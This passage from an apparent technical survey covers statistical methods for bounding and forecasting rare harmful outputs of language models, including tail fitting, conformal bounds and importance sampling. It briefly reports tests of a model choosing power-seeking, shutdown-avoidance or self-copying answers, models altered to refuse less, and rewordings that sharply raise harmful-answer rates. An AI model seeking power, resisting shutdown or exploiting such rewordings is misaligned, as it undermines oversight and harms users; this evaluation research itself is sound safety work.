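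1. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of prompts apart. Its predictions give each prompt a weight, which estimates how many times more common the prompt is in the new mix. Calculate a confidence interval for each weight and use the midpoint.
2. Keep each scored output with a probability equal to its weight divided by b, a number at least as large as the largest weight. The outputs that remain resemble a sample from the new mix.
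3. Apply Kolmogorov–Smirnov or Berk–Jones to these outputs.
4. Loosen the limits to allow for errors in the weights, then calculate the risk measure.

The researchers tried this with 40,000 scored samples from ordinary chatbot data and 38,961 unscored red-team samples, in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic to bound the median toxicity for one system prompt.

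| | Median toxicity on red-team prompts |
|---|---|
| Bound without the correction | 0.00078 |
| Observed on separate test data | 0.00083 |
| Bound with the correction | 0.01541 |

The uncorrected bound was slightly too low. The corrected bound held, but it was about 19 times the observed median. Its confidence level is at least 90% because the researchers allowed a 5% chance of error for the weights and another 5% for the scores.

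A median is even less informative about rare harms than the 92.5th percentile, since half of all answers can exceed it by any amount. Extending the correction to rare harms would require a lot of data because the second step discards so much of it. If one dangerous type of prompt is 100 times as common in the new mix, b must be at least 100, and the step keeps no more than 1% of the scored outputs on average. About 36,000 outputs remained after the researchers set some aside to train the classifier, so around 360 would be left. Even if none of those were harmful, the exact binomial bound would be 0.83%. Reweighting cannot account for a type of prompt that never appears in the scored data.

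### Tighter bounds for a single measure

A Berk–Jones curve limits every risk measure at once, so its bound on any one of them is looser than necessary. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the chosen measure directly and adds a margin of 1.645 standard errors. The paper calls this the L-statistic method, after the statistical term for a weighted average of sorted observations.

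They used it to set a toxicity filter for LLaMA 2 7B, an openly available language model. The model wrote 40 answers to each of 10,000 prompts. A deliberately biased version of Detoxify screened the answers, and the original Detoxify stood in for human raters. They used 6,000 prompts to find the loosest filter that met a CVaR or VaR target and the other 4,000 to check it. The L-statistic, Berk–Jones and Kolmogorov–Smirnov-type bounds all met the CVaR targets. The L-statistic bound was the least conservative, so the model had to generate fewer answers before one passed the filter. Its advantage over the others grew as β rose from 0.5 to 0.9.

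However, the L-statistic guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples, and the normal approximation behind it is least accurate when failures are rare. If every output in a sample scores zero, the estimated standard error and the upper limit are both zero, even with only ten outputs. The theorem assumes continuous scores, so it doesn't strictly cover this case, but scores very close to zero would give almost the same upper limit.

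Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, looked for a bound that is tight in small samples too. They sort n calibration losses, which divide the range of possible losses into n + 1 bins. If m future losses come from the same distribution, every way of distributing them among the bins has the same probability:

m! n! / (m + n)!

With two calibration losses and two future ones, there are six arrangements, each with probability 1/6. For each arrangement, the method moves every future loss to the top of its bin and calculates the risk measure. The upper bound at 90% confidence is the value that the risk measure does not exceed in 90% of the arrangements. When there are too many arrangements to list, the method draws them at random.

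The researchers compared methods using 200 calibration losses and 500 test losses, at 90% confidence. On MS-COCO, the loss was the share of missed objects, and they set a target of 0.4 for CVaR at 0.8.

| Method | Trials that met the target | Average gap between target and observed CVaR | Objects listed per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated Berk–Jones | 100% | 0.325 | 6.8 |
| Occupancy-based | 95.9% | 0.082 | 3.3 |
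| L-statistic | 84.1% | – | – |

The new method came much closer to the target without exceeding the permitted error, so the system could list half as many objects. The L-statistic fell short of 90%, which supports the concern about small samples. Results were similar for finding polyps in medical images and recognising emotions in text. The researchers did not test a generative model.

The proof of the guarantee seems to have a gap for measures such as CVaR. The arrangements are equally likely before anyone sees the calibration losses, but not afterwards. For example, if the highest calibration loss is low, more future losses will land above it. Which arrangements count as worse can also depend on the calibration losses, and the proof doesn't account for both depending on the same losses. The argument works for VaR because the ranking of arrangements is always the same.

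The history of a related bound suggests that this gap may be hard to close. When the measure is the mean and the number of future losses grows without limit, the occupancy bound becomes one that Gaffke proposed in 2005. No one proved Gaffke's bound valid until Vlassis and Thomas did so in 2026, according to Ming, Ramdas and colleagues (2026) in *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means*. In simulations by Ming and colleagues, Gaffke's bound always gave the shortest interval of the methods compared.

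For rare harms, even this very efficient bound is no tighter than the counting bound. With harmful/harmless labels, it equals the Clopper–Pearson bound. With graded scores from 0 to 1, if all n scores are exactly zero, its upper limit on the mean is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the same as the counting bound. Converting this limit on the mean into a limit on the rate requires dividing by the threshold u, which cannot lower it.

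### What a guarantee for a finite test set means

Shi and colleagues' main guarantee covers the risk in the next m outputs, not in the distribution that produces them. The difference matters a lot when m is small.

Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 clean outputs. The chance that any of the next 500 scores higher than all of them is 500/10,500, or 4.8%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that none of the next 500 will do so. The same arrangement formula gives limits for larger batches:

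| Next outputs, m | 95% limit on the number above all 10,000 | Share of m |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 1,000,000 | about 300 | 0.03% |

A limit of zero for 500 outputs doesn't mean the harmful-output rate is zero. The evaluator also cannot apply it to 2,000 consecutive batches of 500 and conclude that a million outputs will be clean, because the chance that none of them exceeds the calibration scores is only about 1%. As m grows, the limit approaches the exact binomial bound of 0.03%.

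### Control when prompts change over time

In *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) adjust a filter after every output, tightening it after high losses and loosening it after low ones. Their method doesn't assume a fixed distribution. After T outputs, the CVaR of the losses so far exceeds the target by at most a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the prompts.

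This guarantee describes outputs that users have already received, from a system whose filter keeps changing. It doesn't estimate a harmful-output rate, and it requires a loss for every output. The constant in the bound grows very quickly as β approaches 1. For losses between 0 and 1, the main term is about 29/√T at β = 0.9, which falls to 0.1 after about 86,000 outputs. At β = 0.9999 it is about 25 million/√T, which falls to 0.1 only after more than 10¹⁶ outputs. These are worst-case figures, so the method may do much better in practice, but the theory gives no useful guarantee for such rare events.

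### What the methods would report at one failure in 10,000

The last column of the table gives the lowest upper bound on the failure rate that each method could have produced from its own sample if the true rate were 10⁻⁴ and the sample contained no failures. Each figure uses the experiment's own confidence level and correction for multiple candidates. The Berk–Jones figures are ranges because its critical value is uncertain.

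| Experiment | Outputs | Chance of seeing no failures | Lowest possible bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy-based method | 200 | 98% | 1.1% for a very large test set |
| Quantile Risk Control, Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 500 | 95% | 9.6% |
| Quantile Risk Control, Berk–Jones | 500 | 95% | 1.8–3.0% |
| Prompt Risk Control, chatbot | 3,500 | 70% | 0.17–0.40% |
| LLaMA 2 toxicity filter, Berk–Jones | 6,000 | 55% | 0.05–0.19% |
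| Prompt Risk Control, red-team prompts | at most 36,000 | at least 3% | at least 0.65% |

Every bound is at least five times the true rate of 0.01%. The red-team experiment had the most data, but its Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound would still be at least 65 times too high.

Such failures would also barely change the risk measures in these experiments. If one output in 10,000 changed from a loss of 0 to a loss of 1, CVaR at 0.9 would rise by at most 0.001, far less than the gap of about 0.2 between the best MS-COCO guarantee and the observed value. VaR at 0.925 and the median would hardly move.

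An evaluator could instead ask for VaR at 0.9999. For a single system at 95% confidence, an order statistic can give an informative limit from about 30,000 outputs, the same number the rule of three requires. Berk–Jones would need roughly 75,000, and one-sided Kolmogorov–Smirnov about 150 million.

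## Experiments: extrapolating from a fitted tail

If a sample contains no harmful outputs, a valid procedure can give an upper limit well below 3/n only if it rules out some output distributions in advance. Evaluators usually do this by fitting a curve to the highest scores. They assume that the pattern in these scores continues beyond the data, and estimate the harmful-output rate from the extended curve.

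### Peaks over threshold

*Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) compares the peaks-over-threshold method to fitting the heights of recorded floods and extrapolating to a "100-year flood" that nobody has yet observed. The method uses only observations above a fitting threshold v. It needs many of them, so v is normally well below the harm threshold u.

Theorems from the 1970s justify the choice of curve. For most continuous distributions, as v rises, the distances above v approach a generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that an exceedance lies more than y above v is then approximately

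[1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the unit of distance, and the shape ξ sets how quickly the tail thins out. At ξ = 0 the formula becomes e^(−y/σ), so the probability falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time y increases by σ. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy and extreme scores are much more common. If ξ is negative, the tail ends at v + σ/|ξ|.

If k of n outputs exceed v, the estimated harmful-output rate is

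p ≈ (k/n) × [1 + ξ(u − v)/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Suppose 500 of 10,000 outputs exceed v, none exceeds u, and u lies 10 scale units above v. With a shape of 0, the estimate is 0.05 × e⁻¹⁰, or 2.3 harmful outputs per million. Extrapolation is attractive because this is far below the exact binomial bound from the same sample, which is 300 per million. But a shape of 0.2 would raise the estimate to 206 per million, and a shape of −0.1 would lower it to zero.

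The estimate also depends on the threshold v. A low threshold includes ordinary scores that don't follow the limiting curve, and a high one leaves too few exceedances to fit. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, reviewed more than 40 ways of choosing a threshold and found none entirely satisfactory. In most cases the middle of a distribution turns into its tail gradually, so there is no "correct threshold".

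They compared methods on summer rainfall in Padova from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen procedures based on the generalized Pareto distribution gave shape parameters from 0.07 to 0.24, but their estimates of the once-a-century daily rainfall all fell between 108 and 125 mm. Other procedures, most of which assume a heavy tail, gave estimates from 48 to 348 mm. The first group's agreement provides limited reassurance because the record covers 139 summers, so a once-a-century value lies within its range. An evaluator estimating a rate of 10⁻⁶ from 10,000 outputs has to extrapolate a hundredfold beyond the data.

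### Anderson–Darling as a check on the fit

The Anderson–Darling test can check whether the exceedances are consistent with a generalized Pareto distribution. The evaluator fits the shape and scale, then computes A² against the fitted distribution. As with a fitted normal distribution, the test needs its own critical values, which here depend on the estimated shape.

Bader, Yan and Zhang (2016), in *Automated Threshold Selection for Extreme Value Analysis via Goodness-of-Fit Tests*, simulated exceedances from seven distributions that are not generalized Pareto. Anderson–Darling was the most powerful of four tests in most cases. The table shows how often it rejected at the 5% level.

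| True distribution of the exceedances | 100 exceedances | 400 exceedances |
|---|---|---|
| Weibull, shape 0.75 | 65% | 98% |
| Gamma, shape 2 | 65% | 100% |
| Lognormal | 28% | 98% |
| Equal mix of generalized Pareto shapes −0.4 and 0.4 | 24% | 80% |
| Weibull, shape 1.25 | 21% | 80% |
| Equal mix of shapes −0.25 and 0.25 | 11% | 33% |
| Equal mix of shapes 0 and 0.4 | 10% | 11% |

With 100 exceedances, the test detects most of these departures less than half the time. The last row is the most worrying for rare harms. Half of its exceedances come from an exponential tail and half from a heavy one, so nearly all sufficiently high scores come from the heavy tail. A single fitted curve can match the observed exceedances well and still understate the probability of higher scores.

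Evaluators can also misuse the test by raising the threshold v until the fit passes. Bader and colleagues found that when they tested ten thresholds without correcting for multiple testing, they falsely rejected at least one two to three times as often as intended. They then tried three stopping rules on winter rainfall at 720 stations in the western United States. One rule rejected every candidate threshold at 348 stations, the uncorrected rule did so at 63, and the third did so at 3. Whether the fit passed depended heavily on the stopping rule, even for rainfall, where the method is well established.

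Belzile and Davison also report that the published critical values hold only for unrounded data, so they do not apply to scores from a judge that can give only five possible scores.

### A difference in shape that disappeared

Zhou applied these methods to language models to test whether tail shape distinguishes models with similar average toxicity. The study used four openly available models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 12-billion-parameter Mistral-Nemo. Each model wrote one continuation for each of 30,000 text openings from RealToxicityPrompts, and Detoxify scored the continuations from 0 to 1.

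Zhou set requirements before these runs. Each model needed at least 500 exceedances, a p-value above 0.05 on the Anderson–Darling test, and a shape estimate that changed by less than 0.05 when the threshold moved by two percentiles. The two models also had to pass equivalence tests on their mean score and on the average of the worst tenth of their scores. If all these requirements were met, a difference in shape would count only if it exceeded 0.10 and the two confidence intervals didn't overlap.

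A pilot shows why the first requirement matters. Zhou ran Qwen2.5-3B on 2,000 prompts, adding four levels of random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside the model. The top 5% of scores gave 100 exceedances at each level.

| Noise level | Estimated shape | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.686 | 0.235 to 1.004 |
| 0.05 | 0.749 | 0.419 to 1.068 |
| 0.25 | 0.971 | 0.652 to 1.325 |
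| 0.50 | 0.899 | 0.506 to 1.238 |

Noise at the 0.25 level seemed to make the tail heavier, changing the fitted shape by 0.28. All four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test, with p-values from 0.61 to 0.86. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the shapes were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009.

The pilot was simply too small. For large samples, the standard error of a shape estimate from k exceedances is about (1 + ξ)/√k, which makes the standard error of the pilot's difference about 0.26. To detect a true difference Δ with 80% power at the 5% level, each model needs

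k ≥ 2(1.96 + 0.84)²(1 + ξ)²/Δ²

| Difference in shape, Δ | Exceedances per model, if ξ is near 0 | Prompts, using the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 393 | 7,860 |
| 0.10 | 1,570 | 31,400 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 125,600 |

These figures are too low for the raw toxicity scores. At a shape of 0.9, the factor (1 + ξ)² is 3.6, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes about 5,700 exceedances, or 113,000 prompts. The larger run therefore couldn't have reliably detected a difference of 0.10, although it does show that the pilot's effect was mostly noise.

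Zhou's rule for accepting a difference is stricter than the formula. In simulations with 1,500 exceedances per model and one model's shape set to 0, the rule accepted a true difference of 0.15 in 90% of trials. It accepted a true difference of 0.10 at most about 46% of the time, because about half of the estimates fall below the 0.10 minimum regardless of sample size.

### A ceiling in the scorer

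Anderson–Darling was more useful at 30,000 prompts. On the raw scores, it rejected three of the four fits.

| Model | Raw scores, top 5%: shape | p-value | Logit scores, top 1%: shape | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.907 | 0.080 | −0.004 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.976 | 0.020 | −0.055 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.934 | 0.004 | −0.099 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 1.210 | 0.002 | −0.179 | 0.25 |

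The raw shape estimates were also reason for caution. A score that cannot exceed 1 cannot have a positive shape. *Web Scale on a Budget* makes the same point about another bounded score, for which a positive shape would describe an impossible tail. Detoxify scores also pile up just below 1. Among Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of continuations, 14% scored above 0.9 and 9% above 0.95, and the estimated shape at that threshold fell to −1.01. At the top of the scale, the scorer no longer ranked outputs by severity. Zhou quotes a fictional threat of murder, a rant about football and an argument between passengers, all of which scored between 0.995 and 0.998.

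Zhou fixed this by applying the logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), which stretches the ends of the scale. It maps scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 to 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. All four fits then passed at the top 1%, with shape parameters close to zero, and Zhou concluded that the tails are light.

The transform clearly helped. For Mistral-Nemo at the top 1%, the p-value rose from 0.002 on raw scores to 0.25 on logit scores. But the evidence for light tails is weaker than it looks in the table. All four fits passed at only one of the five thresholds, the top 1%, and Zhou chose that threshold after seeing the results. It also leaves about 300 exceedances per model, fewer than the study's minimum of 500, and Anderson–Darling is more likely to pass a bad fit when the sample is smaller.

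The shape estimates depended on the threshold. At the top 3%, the estimates for Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 and their intervals didn't overlap, so an evaluator who looked only at that threshold would have reported a difference between the models. The pair met every requirement except stability, which it failed because Qwen's estimate changed by more than 0.05 when Zhou moved the threshold to the top 5% or the top 1%. Across a wider scan of thresholds, the standard deviation of each model's estimates was between 0.11 and 0.19, as large as the differences under study.

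At the top 1%, none of the six pairs of models showed a qualifying difference. Only Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B had averages similar enough to compare, and their shapes differed by 0.095, just under the minimum needed to qualify. Zhou concludes that no effect was detected in the one usable pair, but does not take this as proof that no effect exists.

Zhou also rescored the continuations by how improbable their words were to Qwen2.5-3B, a measure with no ceiling. The Anderson–Darling test rejected every fit at the top 5%, 3% and 1%, with p-values of 0.020 or less. The highest scores went to computer code, website boilerplate and stray end-of-text markers, so the tail was a mixture of unrelated kinds of text, and Zhou expects that no transform will fix that. Harmful outputs may well be a similar mixture, since there is little reason to expect the scores of medical misinformation and weapons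 instructions to lie on one smooth curve.

Zhou tested one set of prompts, four models and two scorers, and has no real example in which a true difference met the requirements. The stability tolerance is a rule of thumb. Zhou does not claim that generalized Pareto fits are unsuitable for language models or that the logit is the best transform, and does not use the fits to estimate a harmful-output rate.

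### How much a passing fit leaves open

Uncertainty about the shape affects an estimated rate far more than it affects a comparison of shapes. We can illustrate this with the pilot without noise, which passed Anderson–Darling, by extending the curve from each end of the interval for its shape while holding the scale fixed.

| Distance above v | Share of exceedances beyond it, shape 0.235 | Shape 1.004 | Ratio |
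|---|---|---|---|
| 10 scale units | 0.58% | 9.1% | 16 |
| 100 scale units | 0.00012% | 1.0% | about 8,000 |

Since 5% of outputs exceed v, the interval for the harmful-output rate at 100 scale units ranges from 0.06 to 500 per million. If none of the 2,000 outputs reached that level, the exact binomial upper bound would be 1,500 per million. Using the upper end of the interval would therefore tighten the bound only threefold, and would require assuming a generalized Pareto tail.

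The example ignores Detoxify's ceiling and the fact that fits with a higher shape usually have a smaller scale, which would narrow the range somewhat. The logit fits avoid the ceiling, but their estimates still depend heavily on the shape. For Qwen2.5-3B, the interval for the shape at the top 1% ran from −0.134 to 0.110. If outputs count as harmful from 10 scale units above the top-1% cutoff, the lower end implies that they are impossible, because the tail stops after 7.5 units, and the upper end implies a rate of 12 per million. Counting 30,000 outputs and finding none harmful would give an upper bound of 100 per million, about eight times the more cautious of these two estimates.

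The Anderson–Darling test can't narrow these ranges, because many other curves in the same family also fit the exceedances. It also can't detect a separate cluster of terrible outputs that the sample missed.

### Forecasts from the ten highest scores

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating a shape by assuming one. For each evaluation query, they measure the elicitation probability, here written q, which can be tiny but informative even when no sampled answer is harmful. They convert it to a score:

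ψ = −ln(−ln q)

They then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ is linear in ψ, aψ + b. This is a generalized Pareto tail with a shape parameter of exactly zero. They fit a and b by least squares to the ten highest scores and extend the line to the score that one query in n should exceed.

Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability q of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. −ln q falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. If the fitted tail is a straight line, each further tenfold increase in queries divides −ln q by another 1.5. One query in 10,000 should reach 0.2%, one in 100,000 should reach 1.7%, and one in a million should reach 6.5%.

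In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could compute exactly with a single pass through the model. For two Claude models and their untuned versions, they forecast the "worst-query risk", which is the highest elicitation probability among all deployment queries. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so 1 means the forecasts were off by a factor of ten on average.

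| Evaluation queries | 10,000 deployment queries | 50,000 | 90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.15 | 2.20 | 1.33 |
| 200 | 1.80 | 1.82 | 1.16 |
| 500 | 1.41 | 1.71 | 1.43 |
| 1,000 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 1.21 |

The average error over all settings was 1.7, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores. Using more evaluation queries generally reduced the error. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the truth. Since the average error from 1,000 queries was above a factor of ten, the remaining forecasts were probably off by factors in the hundreds.

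Two other forecasts are closer to a harmful-output rate. The first was for the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a fixed level, such as 0.5, when that share was less than one divided by the number of evaluation queries. The average error was 0.76 to 0.84 orders of magnitude, or a factor of six to seven, while the simpler method was off by a factor of thousands. The second was for the chance of at least one harmful answer among up to 500,000 queries. With 1,000 evaluation queries, its average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude. These are impressive results for events that the evaluation set didn't contain.

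A specific answer is only a proxy for harm, so the researchers also sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, at least 100 for each of 10,000 queries, and checked them for a keyword indicating harm. The average error in worst-query risk was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. The probabilities were much larger in this experiment, which leaves less room for error on a logarithmic scale. When no evaluation query had reached a probability of 0.5 but a deployment query did, the forecast exceeded 0.5 in 75% of cases. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and Angell and colleagues instead base a worst-query forecast on importance-sampling estimates.

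In a third set of experiments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 system prompts. Extrapolating from the fitted tail predicted the highest probability of a misaligned choice with an average error of 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. When the researchers averaged over groups of questions, the two methods did about equally well.

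None of these forecasts is a confidence bound, and the method gives no measure of their uncertainty. They were too low 34% of the time in the main experiment and 24% of the time on the individual multiple-choice questions. The researchers acknowledge that relying on ten scores makes the forecasts sensitive to the particular evaluation set, which may also be too small to show the true tail. They never tested a deployment more than three orders of magnitude larger than the evaluation, because checking the forecast would have taken millions or billions of queries.

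### What the forecasts assume about future queries

The forecasts assume that deployment queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, which is the only case Jones and colleagues studied. They suggest using past traffic or a small beta test, but note that attackers adapt their queries to the model and that users find new uses for it.

Extrapolation can fail even when evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution, if dangerous queries are a rare and distinct kind. A kind that makes up one query in 10,000 is absent from 90% of evaluation sets of 1,000, but almost certain to appear among 90,000 deployment queries. When the evaluation set contains no queries of that kind, the fitted line describes only the other queries.

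*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on prompts marked as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The score was based on the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, the forecast extrapolated only about eightfold, from 250 prompts to 2,050, and was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low.

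Forecasts can also be too high. This happened on average for Detoxify scores with 5,000 evaluation prompts and 50,000 deployment prompts, probably because the fitted line continued past the scorer's maximum. For the offensive-word score on one small model, forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 evaluation prompts and too high with 25,000, though both had ten times as many deployment prompts as evaluation prompts. An evaluator therefore can't correct the method with a fixed safety margin.

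Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its highest scores follow the line. On the toxic prompts, a version of this training that barely changed the model reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2. They also prove that similarity between test and deployment prompts offers little protection. Two score distributions can be arbitrarily close on standard measures of overall distance, yet the scores that one query in n exceeds can be arbitrarily far apart once n is large enough.

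## Experiments: estimating rare failures by weighted sampling

Importance sampling lets an evaluator estimate how often a model fails without extrapolating to failures that nobody has seen. The evaluator samples answers from a related model that fails often, then corrects for the difference between that model and the deployed one. This works because a language model assigns a probability to every complete answer, so the evaluator can calculate how much likelier an answer is under one model than under the other.

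### The estimator and its variance

Let P be the target model, whose failure rate the evaluator wants, and Q the related model, called the proposal. The evaluator draws n answers to a fixed prompt from Q, and a judge marks each one harmful (h = 1) or harmless (h = 0). Each answer x gets the weight w(x) = P(x)/Q(x), and the estimate is

p̂ = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ)h(xᵢ)

The average of w(x)h(x) under Q is Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x), summed over all possible answers. Q(x) cancels, leaving Σ P(x)h(x), which is p. The estimate is therefore unbiased, as long as Q can produce every harmful answer that P can.

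Suppose there are only two possible answers, one harmful and one harmless. P gives the harmful one with probability p = 10⁻⁴ and Q gives it with probability r = 0.2. The harmful answer has a weight of p/r = 0.0005, so the estimate is 0.0005 times the share of harmful answers in the sample. That share has variance r(1 − r)/n, which gives

Var(p̂) = (p/r)² × r(1 − r)/n = p²(1 − r)/(rn)

About 100 of 500 answers from Q are harmful, and the standard error is 9% of p. A sample of 500 answers from P would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. Sampling directly from P would need 1.25 million answers, 2,500 times as many, to reach the same precision.

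The example is artificial because an evaluator who could calculate the weight would already know p. With a real model, the evaluator can calculate the probability of any one harmful answer, but there are too many such answers to list them all and add up their probabilities.

### A confident underestimate

Now suppose harmful answers take two forms, and the proposal produces only one of them often.

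| | Probability under P | Probability under Q | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 0.00001 | 0.2 | 0.00005 |
| Form B | 0.00009 | 0.000001 | 90 |

A sample of 1,000 answers from Q contains about 200 of form A and, 99.9% of the time, none of form B. The estimate is then about 1 in 100,000, with an apparent 95% interval of 0.88 to 1.12 in 100,000, although the true rate is 10 in 100,000. In the other 0.1% of samples, a single answer of form B raises the estimate to about 9%, which is about 900 times the true rate. The estimator is still unbiased, because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates.

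*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* splits the variance into two parts:

Var(p̂) = (p²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r]

The first part is large when the proposal rarely fails. The second depends on χ², which measures how much the mix of failures under Q differs from the mix under P. In the two-form example, the first part is 4 and the second is about 810,000. The true standard error is 28 times p, compared with about 3 times p for 1,000 direct answers, so this proposal gives a less precise estimate than direct sampling. But the evaluator would calculate a standard error of only about 6% from the sample.

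*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) describes a theorem by Chatterjee and Diaconis that gives the required sample size as roughly e^D, where D is the average of ln(w/p) over the target's harmful answers. The formula gives 5 samples for the first example and about 213,000 for the second. The second figure is somewhat low, because form B appears on average only once in a million answers.

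### From single tokens to whole answers

Wu and Hilton (2025), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the narrower problem of estimating how often a random prompt would lead a model to output a particular token. Their models always chose the most probable next token, so the randomness came only from the prompt. Importance sampling, which here meant choosing prompts that made the token more likely, worked better than the main alternative.

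That alternative splits the model's internal state on each of n prompts into two parts and recombines every first part with every second part. This gives n² combinations, so 10,000 prompts can produce estimates as low as 10⁻⁸ instead of 10⁻⁴. The method assumes the two parts are independent. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that the method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, which can bias the estimate.

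Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to complete answers, using the 313 harmful requests and five models described earlier. For each target model, they used a proposal model altered to refuse less often, which they chose using a tenth of the requests. They drew 1,000 answers to each request from the proposal and compared the resulting estimate with the share of harmful answers among 10,000 from the target. Most estimates were close to the direct counts, and importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers to match them. They report that 500 answers are enough to estimate rates of around 10⁻⁴.

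The direct counts are a weak reference for the rarest failures. One harmful answer in 10,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate from 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. The researchers also excluded requests that produced no harmful answers in 10,000 attempts. This removed about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four-fifths for Olmo-3-7B, leaving about 56 requests. The results are good evidence for rates down to about 10⁻⁴ but do not test the many lower estimates.

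The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and for made-up facts, with 20 prompts for each. It was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer behaviour.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* tested much lower rates by choosing events whose probabilities could be calculated precisely. In most cases, the event was a particular token appearing anywhere in the answer. At each step of an ordinary answer, the model gives the probability that this token comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears, then averaging the sums over answers, gives an accurate reference value even if the token never appears.

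For events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method used on average over 800 times less computation than direct sampling, including the computation for training the proposal. With 128 answers per estimate from GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error averaged a factor of 16 for events with probabilities below 10⁻⁷. The reduction in computation may not carry over to harmful answers, which are harder to define and can take more varied forms.

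*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses another approach, from statistical physics, that repeatedly modifies complete texts and favours changes that make them more extreme. In the comparison by the developers of Iterative Unalignment, this approach found no examples of events with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵.

### Rewording a request

Angell and colleagues asked the language model Grok-3 to write 25 ordinary rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat the tested model's safeguards. Rewording a request often changed the estimated rate of harmful answers by several orders of magnitude. For one request, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most harmful rewording, and the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about one in eight million to 28%.

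These examples probably exaggerate the effect somewhat, because the highest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, and the lowest could be underestimates that appear precise, like those in the two-form example. The researchers therefore checked 100 requests by direct sampling, drawing 100 answers to each request's original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate.

| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, original wording | Most harmful rewording |
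|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

The effect is clearly real, at least for the worst of 25 rewordings. A model could therefore give 10,000 clean answers to one wording of a request and a harmful answer one time in five to another.

### The forecast for unseen requests

Angell and colleagues also used these estimates to forecast the worst request that a deployed model would receive. Let G(t) be the share of requests with a harmful-answer rate of at most t. Among m independent new requests, the chance that at least one has a higher rate is

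1 − G(t)^m

If one request in 1,000 exceeds t, the chance that at least one new request exceeds it is 9.5% for 100 requests and 99.5% for 5,400. The researchers took G directly from the evaluation requests without fitting a tail, so they could not forecast a higher rate than they had already seen.

They randomly assigned 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to an evaluation set and the rest to a "deployment" set, and the forecasts were accurate. But the paper does not mention keeping rewordings of the same request together. If they assigned each rewording separately, the chance that all 25 versions of a given request ended up in the same set is only about 1 in 7,500. Almost every request would then have appeared in both sets, typically with seven or eight versions in the evaluation set.

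This makes the forecast look more accurate than it would be on truly new requests, because the "unseen" requests were mostly rewordings of ones already seen. Splitting by original request would leave about 93 of the 309 original requests for evaluation, and if only one of the 309 were especially dangerous, the evaluation set would omit it 70% of the time. The forecast's advantage may be small, since rates vary so much between rewordings, but measuring it would require a split by original request.

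The harmful-output rate is an average over the deployment distribution, so even an accurate forecast of the worst request would not give that rate. Angell and colleagues used fixed benchmark requests and suggest modelling ordinary users' prompts in future work.

### Extrapolating between two models

Logit-path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, also uses a less safe version of the target. Both models score every possible next token, and the method blends their scores in varying proportions. The evaluator measures how often several blends produce harmful answers, fits a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extends the line to the target alone. If blends containing 40%, 60% and 80% of the target produce harmful answers 10%, 1% and 0.1% of the time, the estimate for the target is 0.01%.

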